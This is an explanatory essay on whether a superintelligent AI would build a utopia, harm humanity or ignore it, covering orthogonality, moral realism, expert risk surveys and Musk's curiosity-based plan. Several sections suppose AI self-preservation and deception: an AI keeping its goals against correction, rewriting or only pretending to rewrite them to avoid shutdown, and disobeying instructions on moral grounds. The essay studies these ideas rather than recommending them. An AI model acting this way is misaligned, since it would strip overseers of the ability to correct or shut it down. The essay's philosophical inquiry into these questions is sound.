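# Would a superintelligent AI build a utopia or fight humanity, and why is it imagined as alien and god-like?

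## What is a superintelligence, and what do people expect it to do?

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. No such machine exists yet, but people have argued for decades about what one would do. Some expect it to build a very good world, while others expect it to push humans aside or ignore them. Many on every side imagine it as an alien mind that quickly grows to god-like power.

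Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. Although they achieve things no individual could, they don't function as a single intellect, and in many fields they do worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. The definition allows a superintelligence to be made of any material, so it could be a single computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue.

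AI in late 2026 is much closer to that bar than it was a year earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites tests from April 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that by October *Le Monde* was quoting a complaint that OpenAI had "annihilated" a whole field of mathematical research. Shengjia Zhao, one of the 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that the labs were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which is nearly Bostrom's definition.

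### Goals, and two meanings of "rational"

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else, just as most people want a dentist's appointment only for the sake of their teeth. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match what humans want.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence's designers would choose its final goals, and that these could be almost anything. One AI might aim above all to serve humanity and have no wish to revolt, while another might aim to make as many paperclips as possible and do all it could to stop anyone from changing that goal. Philosophers now use the name "orthogonality thesis" for the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

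Whether a superintelligence would rationally pursue a utopia depends on what "rationally" means. Economists and most AI researchers are referring to instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing ways to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Many moral philosophers think a rational agent also responds to reasons about which goals to have, and gives up a goal when it sees that the goal isn't worth having.

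Suppose the paperclip maker finds a cure for cancer, and publishing it would take an hour of factory time. If rationality is only skill at choosing means, the machine reasons perfectly well when it deletes the cure, unless healthy humans would bring it more paperclips than the lost hour. If rationality also means responding to reasons, and the suffering of cancer patients gives any agent a reason to act, then deleting the cure is a mistake. A more rational machine would publish it, and might well give up its goal of making paperclips. Both sides can agree that the machine is brilliant, but they disagree about what rationality is.

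Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that thinking makes one better at it. But an agent may work out what is right and still not care about doing it. Bostrom did not infer that a superintelligence good at ethics would behave well, and he called it crucial that designers give it human-friendly motivations.

### Four expectations

Some people hope that a superintelligence would build a good world, or at least keep humans in it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued that an AI determined to understand the universe would want humanity around because humans are interesting. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop technologies that would, among other things, end ageing and disease, but he thought humans could count on the benefit only if its designers had got its motivations right.

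Others expect it to fight humans or displace them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon feared systems that people would find difficult or impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon in public and, according to Klainerman, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

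A superintelligence might also be indifferent to people. The standard example is the paperclip maker, whose goal doesn't mention humans at all. An indifferent AI could still harm people, just as builders kill ants on a building site without hating them.

It may be a mistake even to ask what the machine would do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", something people use and control as they do other technologies. On that view, AI remains a tool, and its owners decide whether it leads to a good world or a bad one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes one researcher who was worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about how people deploy far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. Bostrom had argued earlier that a general superintelligence could take the initiative and make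 its own plans, so it is better to think of it as an agent rather than a tool.

Few people hold just one of these expectations. Musk hopes for a curious AI, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk of catastrophe as 10–30%.

### Behaviour, mind and power

All four expectations concern how a superintelligence would behave. People easily confuse this with two separate questions, what its mind would be like and how powerful it would become. A mind much like ours could be a tyrant, while a very alien one could be devoted to human welfare. Bostrom remarked that humans rarely make willing slaves, but that may not be true of other kinds of mind. A machine that hated everyone would pose little danger if it had no more power than a pocket calculator.

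Still, an answer to one question changes the plausible answers to the others. The stranger the mind, the less people can learn about its behaviour by imagining themselves in its place. This weakens the guess that it would feel grateful to its makers as much as the guess that it would resent them. The AI's power also affects how it would behave. If it needs people to run the power stations, it has a reason to keep them alive and bargain with them, whatever its final goals. Once it can run the stations itself, that reason is gone, and how it treats people depends on those goals.

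How quickly an AI becomes superintelligent also matters. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. This could happen through an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Designers who had given the machine a slightly wrong goal would then have very little time to notice. If its power grew slowly, they might be able to catch the same error and recall the product, though the recall would be expensive.

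### What researchers and forecasters expect

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also polls the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both the first survey, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

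Experts and superforecasters are optimistic on the whole. In the survey's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a somewhat or very positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The ninth wave, in May and June, dealt with disasters. Panelists gave the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

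| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid world is the relevant one here because its AI nearly meets Bostrom's definition. A 10% chance of mass death this century is consistent with the optimism of the eighth wave, since a person can think that a gamble will probably go well and still think it is a terrible gamble. However, the question does not distinguish between an AI that turns on people and a war in which people use AI weapons, so the 10% is not a forecast of what a superintelligence would choose to do.

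O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a larger group, whose answers look much calmer. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Among these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an earlier official survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%.

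The team took this as a sign that researchers see AI as normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. That may be right about many of them, but the 3% is weak support for it. Respondents were naming their single greatest worry, not estimating a probability, and someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably worry more about fake news, which is already here. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5%. The mean across 1,321 replies was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

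Opinion may also have shifted since the summer of 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could support such a policy without expecting the worst.

Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how bad an outcome has to be to count. The LEAP experts who gave a 10% chance of a tenth of humanity dying gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They mostly had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe within five years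 under business as usual, but a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. We can't infer much from either result about whether a superintelligence would fight humanity.

Who answers matters just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that put a slightly altered version of Grace's question to people who had come to hear about AI risk. Their median answer was already between 40% and 60% before the event began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that put Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Because such models learn from text in which humans argue about this subject, their 10% probably reflects the human debate more than it adds an independent estimate.

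Individual experts disagree far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such estimates are hard to compare because their time frames and conditions differ. Klainerman reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

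The numbers differ partly because experts disagree about what kind of thing AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps: those who view AI as a controllable tool and give low probabilities of disaster, and those who view it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. Part of the gap may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Familiarity with the case for alarm is still poor evidence that the case is sound, because people who find an argument persuasive are the ones who go on to study it, as the Harvard audience suggests.

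There is better evidence on how fast these groups expect AI to improve, and their forecasts have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated it, though the experts did so less than the other two. LEAP shows the same pattern on a small scale. In spring 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

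If forecasters tend to expect too little progress, the rapid column in the table above deserves more weight than they would give it, and its long-run figures are five times those of the slow column. That tendency wouldn't show whether the 10% is too high or too low. Nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes, and a good record at predicting benchmarks is only weak evidence of that skill.

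## Would greater intelligence make an AI morally good?

Some philosophers think a superintelligent AI would treat people well simply because it was intelligent, even if its designers had given it a foolish goal. On this view, an AI built to make paperclips would become less dangerous as it got smarter, because it would eventually realize that people matter, unlike paperclips.

### The argument from moral truth

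Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists what must be true for intelligence to make an AI good in this way:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. This view is moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover those truths.
3. Any such agent that knows the moral truth will act on it. This relies on moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates whoever makes it.

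Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he accepts that if it is true, most of his own reasons for fearing a paperclip maker fail.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A correct proof holds whether a human, an AI or an alien finds it. If morality works like that, a machine that finds proofs we missed might also find moral truths we missed. But philosophers, unlike mathematicians, have no agreed way to check their claims. Sekatskaya thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AI would come to agree on morality, but it isn't certain, because it is unclear what the moral truths are or how anyone would discover them.

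Clear thinking might change what an agent wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Many people feel that this man is making a mistake and would stop if he thought about it properly. A moral realist can say the same of a machine that would trade a million lives for one more paperclip.

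Many specialists accept parts of this argument, but fewer accept all of it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what morality is. In it, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Timothy Williamson is a realist who rejects it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, examines Williamson's 2025 book and questions whether knowing the moral facts would settle what to do.

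### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

People who reject this optimism usually rely on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) states it cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he claims only that nearly every final goal could, in principle, belong to an agent of almost any intelligence. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality. Parfit's man could be highly intelligent in this sense and still not care what happens to him on Tuesdays.

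People use the orthogonality thesis to make two different claims. The weak claim is that a highly intelligent mind with a terrible goal is logically possible. The strong claim is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the AIs people actually build, so we can't infer anything about a system's goals from how intelligent it is. Bostrom made only the weak claim, and added that giving an AI a particular goal might be hard in practice.

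The weak form of the thesis is very difficult to deny. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, sets aside a few odd cases, such as goals too complicated for a machine to store and the goal of being stupid. Apart from these, anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that some goal is impossible for any highly capable machine to have, even if a human society spent a million years and huge resources trying to build a machine with that goal. It is hard to see why making paperclips would be such a goal.

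The strong form is much less secure. Dung finds some support for it in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Some video-game systems learned to collect rewards forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game properly. But those systems had narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could produce a system that handles the full range of real-world tasks. Today's language models also learn many human values from their training text, so their goals and abilities have a common source.

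The case for danger requires only that training produces bad goals often enough to worry about, not that the strong form is true. The weak form doesn't establish this, because it shows only that bad goals are possible. A shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but nobody expects it to. Those who fear a superintelligence must therefore show that bad goals are likely, and their case depends mostly on that step.

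### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for danger contains a logical mistake. They reduce the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, the flexible kind that people have. The orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental rationality, the ability to choose effective means to a goal, so on their view the conclusion doesn't follow.

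Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who warn of disaster imagine it reasoning that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't imagine it reasoning that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of reasoning but not the second. If the program can think beyond the game to the risk of being turned off, it should also be able to ask whether winning is worth the trouble. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

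Häggström replies that the program could think all of these thoughts. It might work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's total happiness, but it would not care, because its only goal is to win at Go. On this account, the argument that AI is dangerous holds even if the machine has every human mental ability, including skill at ethics, so the supposed double meaning does not weaken it.

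I would be too quick to treat that as settled, though, if "better" can mean more than "better for winning at Go".

A moral realist thinks greater intelligence can make an AI morally good, and Häggström concedes that his reply assumes otherwise. Müller and Cannon allow that an AI might see what is right and lack the motivation to do it, but they say this claim needs its own argument.

### From knowing to caring

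Dung argues that skill at moral reasoning is part of intelligence, which the orthogonality thesis separates from final goals. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to act on its moral conclusions, however well it reasoned about ethics.

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that a highly intelligent AI might be hard to build without moral sensitivity. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that people learn moral values and other kinds of understanding together. This is a reason to doubt the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but the evidence comes from human brains, and an AI could develop the same abilities in a different way.

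Internalism makes motivation part of moral judgement, but Dung argues that this only changes what counts as a moral judgement, not whether a superintelligence would care about morality. Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no pull to follow it. A strict internalist will accept that such a professor could exist, but will say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge that anything is wrong and only uses the word as other people use it. Likewise, a superintelligence could say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that it never made a real moral judgement, but that wouldn't prevent the killing. Many internalists hold a weaker view anyway, on which moral judgement motivates only agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

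A moral realist can reasonably reply that a machine that doesn't really grasp that killing is wrong has missed an important truth, which a mind that outperforms us in every field shouldn't miss. The forum essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues along these lines that moral truths that motivate whoever understands them would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals. But Bostrom had already pointed out that an agent could be a perfect planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand such truths fully. Such a planner might not deserve the name "superintelligence", but it could still take over the world.

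The optimistic case therefore depends most on its weakest step, from knowing what is right to wanting to do it. The case still deserves some weight. Suppose someone gives the Tall Order a one-in-four chance of being true and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is false. If a moral AI would be safe, they should lower their estimate of the overall risk to 15%.

### Intelligence and values that develop together

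Another optimistic argument doesn't depend on moral truths. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence requires a rich set of values, because values direct an agent's attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Animals cope because evolution gave them many rough guides, such as pain, fear and a dislike of bitter food, which rule out most options before any reasoning starts. Heylighen thinks an AI with a single overriding goal would lack such guides and be overwhelmed by the possibilities, so it could never become clever enough to take over.

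This is a serious objection to the picture of a mind with one goal and unlimited skill, but it shows only that an intelligent agent needs some values, which needn't be good. A burglar, for example, can be excellent at judging which windows matter for a break-in. Chess is also a poor example for Heylighen, because the program AlphaZero plays far better than any human and its only goal is winning. It learned which moves deserve attention from the results of its own games.

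Sekatskaya describes a different way minds might develop shared values. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because they faced similar problems, and social agents might develop similar norms because they all need to cooperate. A species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out, so almost any social species will have a rule against it. But such a rule protects members of the group, so an AI that cooperated mainly with other AIs could follow it without extending it to us.

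*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also doesn't rely on moral truth. It treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for minds with limited resources, which must trade off how many beings they take into account against how deeply they think about the effects on each. More computing power would ease this trade-off, so a superintelligence could consider every person on Earth in detail. But this would help only if the machine already cared about people, since a con artist also considers them in detail.

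### Why an AI might keep a bad goal

A superintelligence might not outgrow a bad goal, even though people sometimes change their deepest aims. The usual argument is that an agent judges a possible change by the goals it has now. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, which would nearly always mean keeping its current goal. Keeping its goal is therefore an instrumental goal for an agent, whatever its final goal is.

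An AI would protect good goals too. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies and might even make them enjoy killing them. Nobody with normal feelings would take it, even for a large reward. Similarly, an AI that truly cared about people would refuse to delete that concern, although Sekatskaya doubts that an AI would come to truly care about values humans had forced on it.

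Bostrom suggests that humans let their goals drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. Dung compares a machine's final goal with our need for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. A simpler explanation may be that people change their plans while their values stay the same. A person who gives up a career to look after a sick parent usually cared about the parent all along. An AI with many competing goals might revise its plans in the same way and appear to be changing its values. The argument that an AI would resist changes to its goals is strongest for a machine with one clear final goal, and it isn't obvious that a superintelligence would have one.

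In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument that a rational agent would preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never violates this requirement, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about goals that simply lapse. But an agent that plans to rewrite its own code still has the old goal while it is choosing, so that choice may be irrational. Even if an agent can drop a goal without acting irrationally, their argument gives no reason to think a kinder goal is more likely to replace it.

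### Changing goals to become a better partner

An agent's present goal can also give it a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip-making AI that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them, because they know the AI would break it once it no longer feared them. So the AI rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

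Changing its goals could help the machine make more paperclips. Suppose that with its old goal it would make 100 tonnes if it kept running, but it has a 90% chance of being switched off first, so it can expect only 10 tonnes. With the new goals it would make 50 tonnes, and the chance of being switched off falls to 10%, so it can expect 45 tonnes. The change is therefore a good one even by the standard of its old goal. By the time the machine is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer aims to do so.

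Miller and colleagues say that an AI will usually change its own goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its goals. If they can't, the AI would do better to pretend to change. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the world would not need to please anyone, and Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis holds fully in that case.

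An AI can also become a better partner without becoming morally good. The same reasoning could lead it to adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, because that desire would make its threats believable. Miller and colleagues expect that if many AIs compete, the survivors will end up with almost identical goals, suited to dealing with one another. Those goals might include nothing about humans.

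### Whose utopia?

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence that wanted to build a good world would follow them, and people might not like the result. One candidate for the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and suffering matter. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what a superintelligence would do if that theory were true. It would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so it would kill us. For designers who could still choose the machine's values, Bostrom proposed a compromise of leaving the Milky Way to humans and animals and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium.

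Moral truth might instead protect people from this kind of utopia. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. If Gewirth was right, a morally perfect AI couldn't turn people into hedonium, or even force them into a pleasant life they hadn't chosen. So whether humans would be safe with a moral AI depends on what morality requires. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though it might happen without harming anyone. Dung remarks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

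A moral AI wouldn't be obedient either. Sekatskaya points out that an AI that discovered a conflict between its instructions and the moral truth would have a duty to disobey. It might object to being treated as a mere tool. If animal suffering matters as much as some philosophers believe, it might also close every slaughterhouse in the world, regardless of what voters thought.

If there are no moral truths, an AI that wants a good world must get its idea of "good" from somewhere else, and humans don't agree on what is good. Heylighen notes that people can't even agree on whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harm. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are complex and hard to specify, and that a simple substitute could be disastrous. Heylighen retells Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI that measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe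 with tiny smiley faces.

Copying human values exactly might not be ideal even if it were possible. Our moral feelings evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this raises basic problems for AI alignment. They favour a parliamentary approach, which would give competing moral views a say, as a parliament does for political parties. Someone would still have to decide which views to include, and whether to represent animals, future generations or the AI itself.

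How much such an AI would override people depends on how much it values their freedom to choose. Nearly everyone agrees that smoking is bad for smokers. An AI that cared only about health would get rid of cigarettes, while one that also cared about freedom might publish the risks and leave cigarettes on sale. Both would be trying to build a good world, but smokers would have no say in which AI they got.

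## Would a curious AI keep humans because they are interesting?

An AI might spare people out of curiosity, even if it didn't care about right and wrong. Elon Musk hopes that a machine built to understand the universe would keep humans because they are worth studying. Curiosity is a less demanding requirement than morality, but it makes human survival depend on how interesting people are and on what else the AI could study.

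### Musk's argument

*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reported that Musk introduced xAI in July 2023 by saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence, and he doubted that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were as interesting. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), quotes another of Musk's reasons, which is that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Curiosity seemed to avoid that choice.

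Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI whose goal is to understand the universe should want intelligence to survive and spread, because only something that exists and can think can understand it. The AI should also want to see what becomes of humanity. If it killed everyone, it would never find out, and it would gain only enough material for a few more robots much like those it already had. Musk admitted that "these things are only probabilities" and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

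Musk's plan includes truth for a different reason. He thinks an AI that has to hold contradictory beliefs could go mad. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On his reading, HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it decides to take them there dead. Musk later added beauty to the plan. In a remark quoted on the website Quotewise, he says that truth will keep AI sane, curiosity "will foster humanity", and a sense of beauty will make the future great.

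Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge, and he often compares us with chimpanzees to explain why. Years before he founded xAI, he told Axios that humans had pushed the other great apes into small habitats, cages and zoos, and that the same could happen to us. By 2026 he was using the comparison partly to reassure. He told Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected zones instead. In July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that chimpanzees could hardly be in charge of people, but that a curious, truth-seeking AI would still look after humanity. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he suggested on Walter Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, which aired in October, that a superintelligence might have as little interest in ruling people as people have in managing chimpanzees in a forest.

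The history of chimpanzees supports the warning at least as well as the reassurance. Chimpanzees survive, but humans have taken much of their forest without hating them. Curiosity hasn't kept them safe either. Laboratories infected them with hepatitis because their bodies are so much like ours, and American laboratories stopped partly because people came to think such research was wrong.

### Schmidhuber's less flattering version

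By 2017, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on AI since the 1980s, was arguing that curiosity would not keep most AIs interested in humans for long. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes AIs that set their own goals and invent their own experiments, like "little scientists". He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that such AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilization that produced them, but once they understood these things, they would lose interest and learn most from other AIs. Some might stay fascinated for longer, but he expects most to turn to space. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American, he notes that Earth's thin film of life receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

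Schmidhuber finds this comforting. He told the consultancy BCG that people are smarter than ants but haven't killed them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans. According to Teslarati, he spent hours trying to calm Musk's fears. Musk thinks people will be safe because the AI will stay interested in them. Schmidhuber thinks they will be safe because it will get bored and leave, but its boredom would protect them only if it had no use for the land they live on.

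### Learning and surprise

Both predictions depend on what "curious" means. One precise meaning is a desire for information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to reduce an agent's uncertainty about the world. Suppose an AI has several hypotheses and gives each a probability *p*. Its uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Two equally likely hypotheses give one bit of uncertainty, and four give two bits. The information gain from an observation is the AI's current H minus the average H it expects afterwards.

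For example, the AI might think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It starts with one bit of uncertainty. If it flips the coin and sees tails, it knows the coin is fair and has no uncertainty left. If it sees heads, which has a probability of three in four, the two-headed coin becomes twice as likely as the fair one, which leaves 0.92 bits. On average it will have 0.69 bits left, so the information gain is 0.31 bits.

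Once the AI knows that the coin is fair, more flips teach it nothing, even though it still can't predict them. An agent that sought surprise instead of information gain would get a full bit of surprise from every flip and could keep flipping the coin forever. AI researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because such an agent could also watch random static on a television forever.

Alexander raises the same worry about Musk's plan. An AI that finds the most complex things most interesting might prefer random noise to people and replace them with it. Measuring interest by information gain removes this particular danger, because noise stops being informative once the AI knows it is noise.

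### What the formal work proves

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed a theoretical agent with no teacher or rewards, whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. This first version seeks surprise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that surprise and information gain are the same in a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance and an agent can be surprised only by what it doesn't know. In a world with real randomness, noise distracts an agent that seeks surprise.

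Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent called KL-KSA. It starts with a probability for each possible world, updates the probabilities as it observes, and chooses the actions it expects to give it the most information over its lifetime. They proved that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

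A curious agent may also be harder to fool, including by itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau imagined giving several kinds of agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent feed itself any observations it likes. An agent that wants rewards has a strong reason to use the box, because it can constantly show itself the highest reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would soon have nothing left to learn from the box and would go back to studying the world. This supports Musk's claim that an AI that wants to understand the universe must avoid delusions.

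None of these results makes the agent safe for people. KL-KSA avoids traps that are bad for its own learning, but an Earth without humans needn't be one of them, because the agent could still study the rest of the universe. Its goal doesn't include anyone's welfare. The result about untaken actions is more encouraging, since such an agent can learn what would happen to a city without water without ever cutting off the supply. This result also helps with another of Alexander's scenarios, in which an AI destroys the solar system to become certain about everything in it. KL-KSA's goal includes learning what would have followed from its other choices, and it couldn't learn that by destroying the evidence.

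KL-KSA is also a mathematical ideal. In its most general form, it considers every world a computer could simulate, which no real machine could do.

### People or a telescope

Whether an AI seeking information would keep humans depends on what else it could do with their land. Suppose it can either watch the people who live there or replace them with a telescope. Watching people yields 5 bits in the first year, but the yield halves each year as the AI comes to understand them. The telescope yields 2 bits every year. The table also includes two cases in which human culture keeps producing something new, so the yield from watching people never falls below 1.5 bits in one case and 3 bits in the other.

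| Year | Humans, halving each year | Humans, never below 1.5 | Humans, never below 3 | Telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, the AI should replace the people with the telescope at the start of the third year, because that year it would learn 1.25 bits from the people and 2 from the telescope. Over ten years it would learn 23.5 bits this way, compared with about 10 if it kept watching the people. This example puts numbers on Schmidhuber's prediction, except that here the AI stays and takes the land.

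Endless novelty saves the people only if they produce enough of it each year. At 1.5 bits a year, they are still producing new music, jokes and religions, but the AI chooses the telescope over them in the third year. At 3 bits, the AI chooses them every year until it invents a telescope that provides 4, which a superintelligence would probably be able to do.

Musk's remark about robots suggests a better defence. The first telescope might provide 2 bits of information a year, but the thousandth would cover much the same sky and might add only 0.01. An AI that already had 999 telescopes would therefore learn more by keeping people than by replacing them with another telescope, even if people provided just 0.1 bits a year. It might never need the land people live on, since it would have the whole solar system to build in. But the defence weakens if the AI can think of many different things to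 build. Patel suggested that it could make a million varieties of robot, each of which might be as new to it as we are.

A curious AI might learn even less from the eight-billionth person than from the thousandth telescope, so it might keep ten thousand people and use the space that everyone else had occupied.

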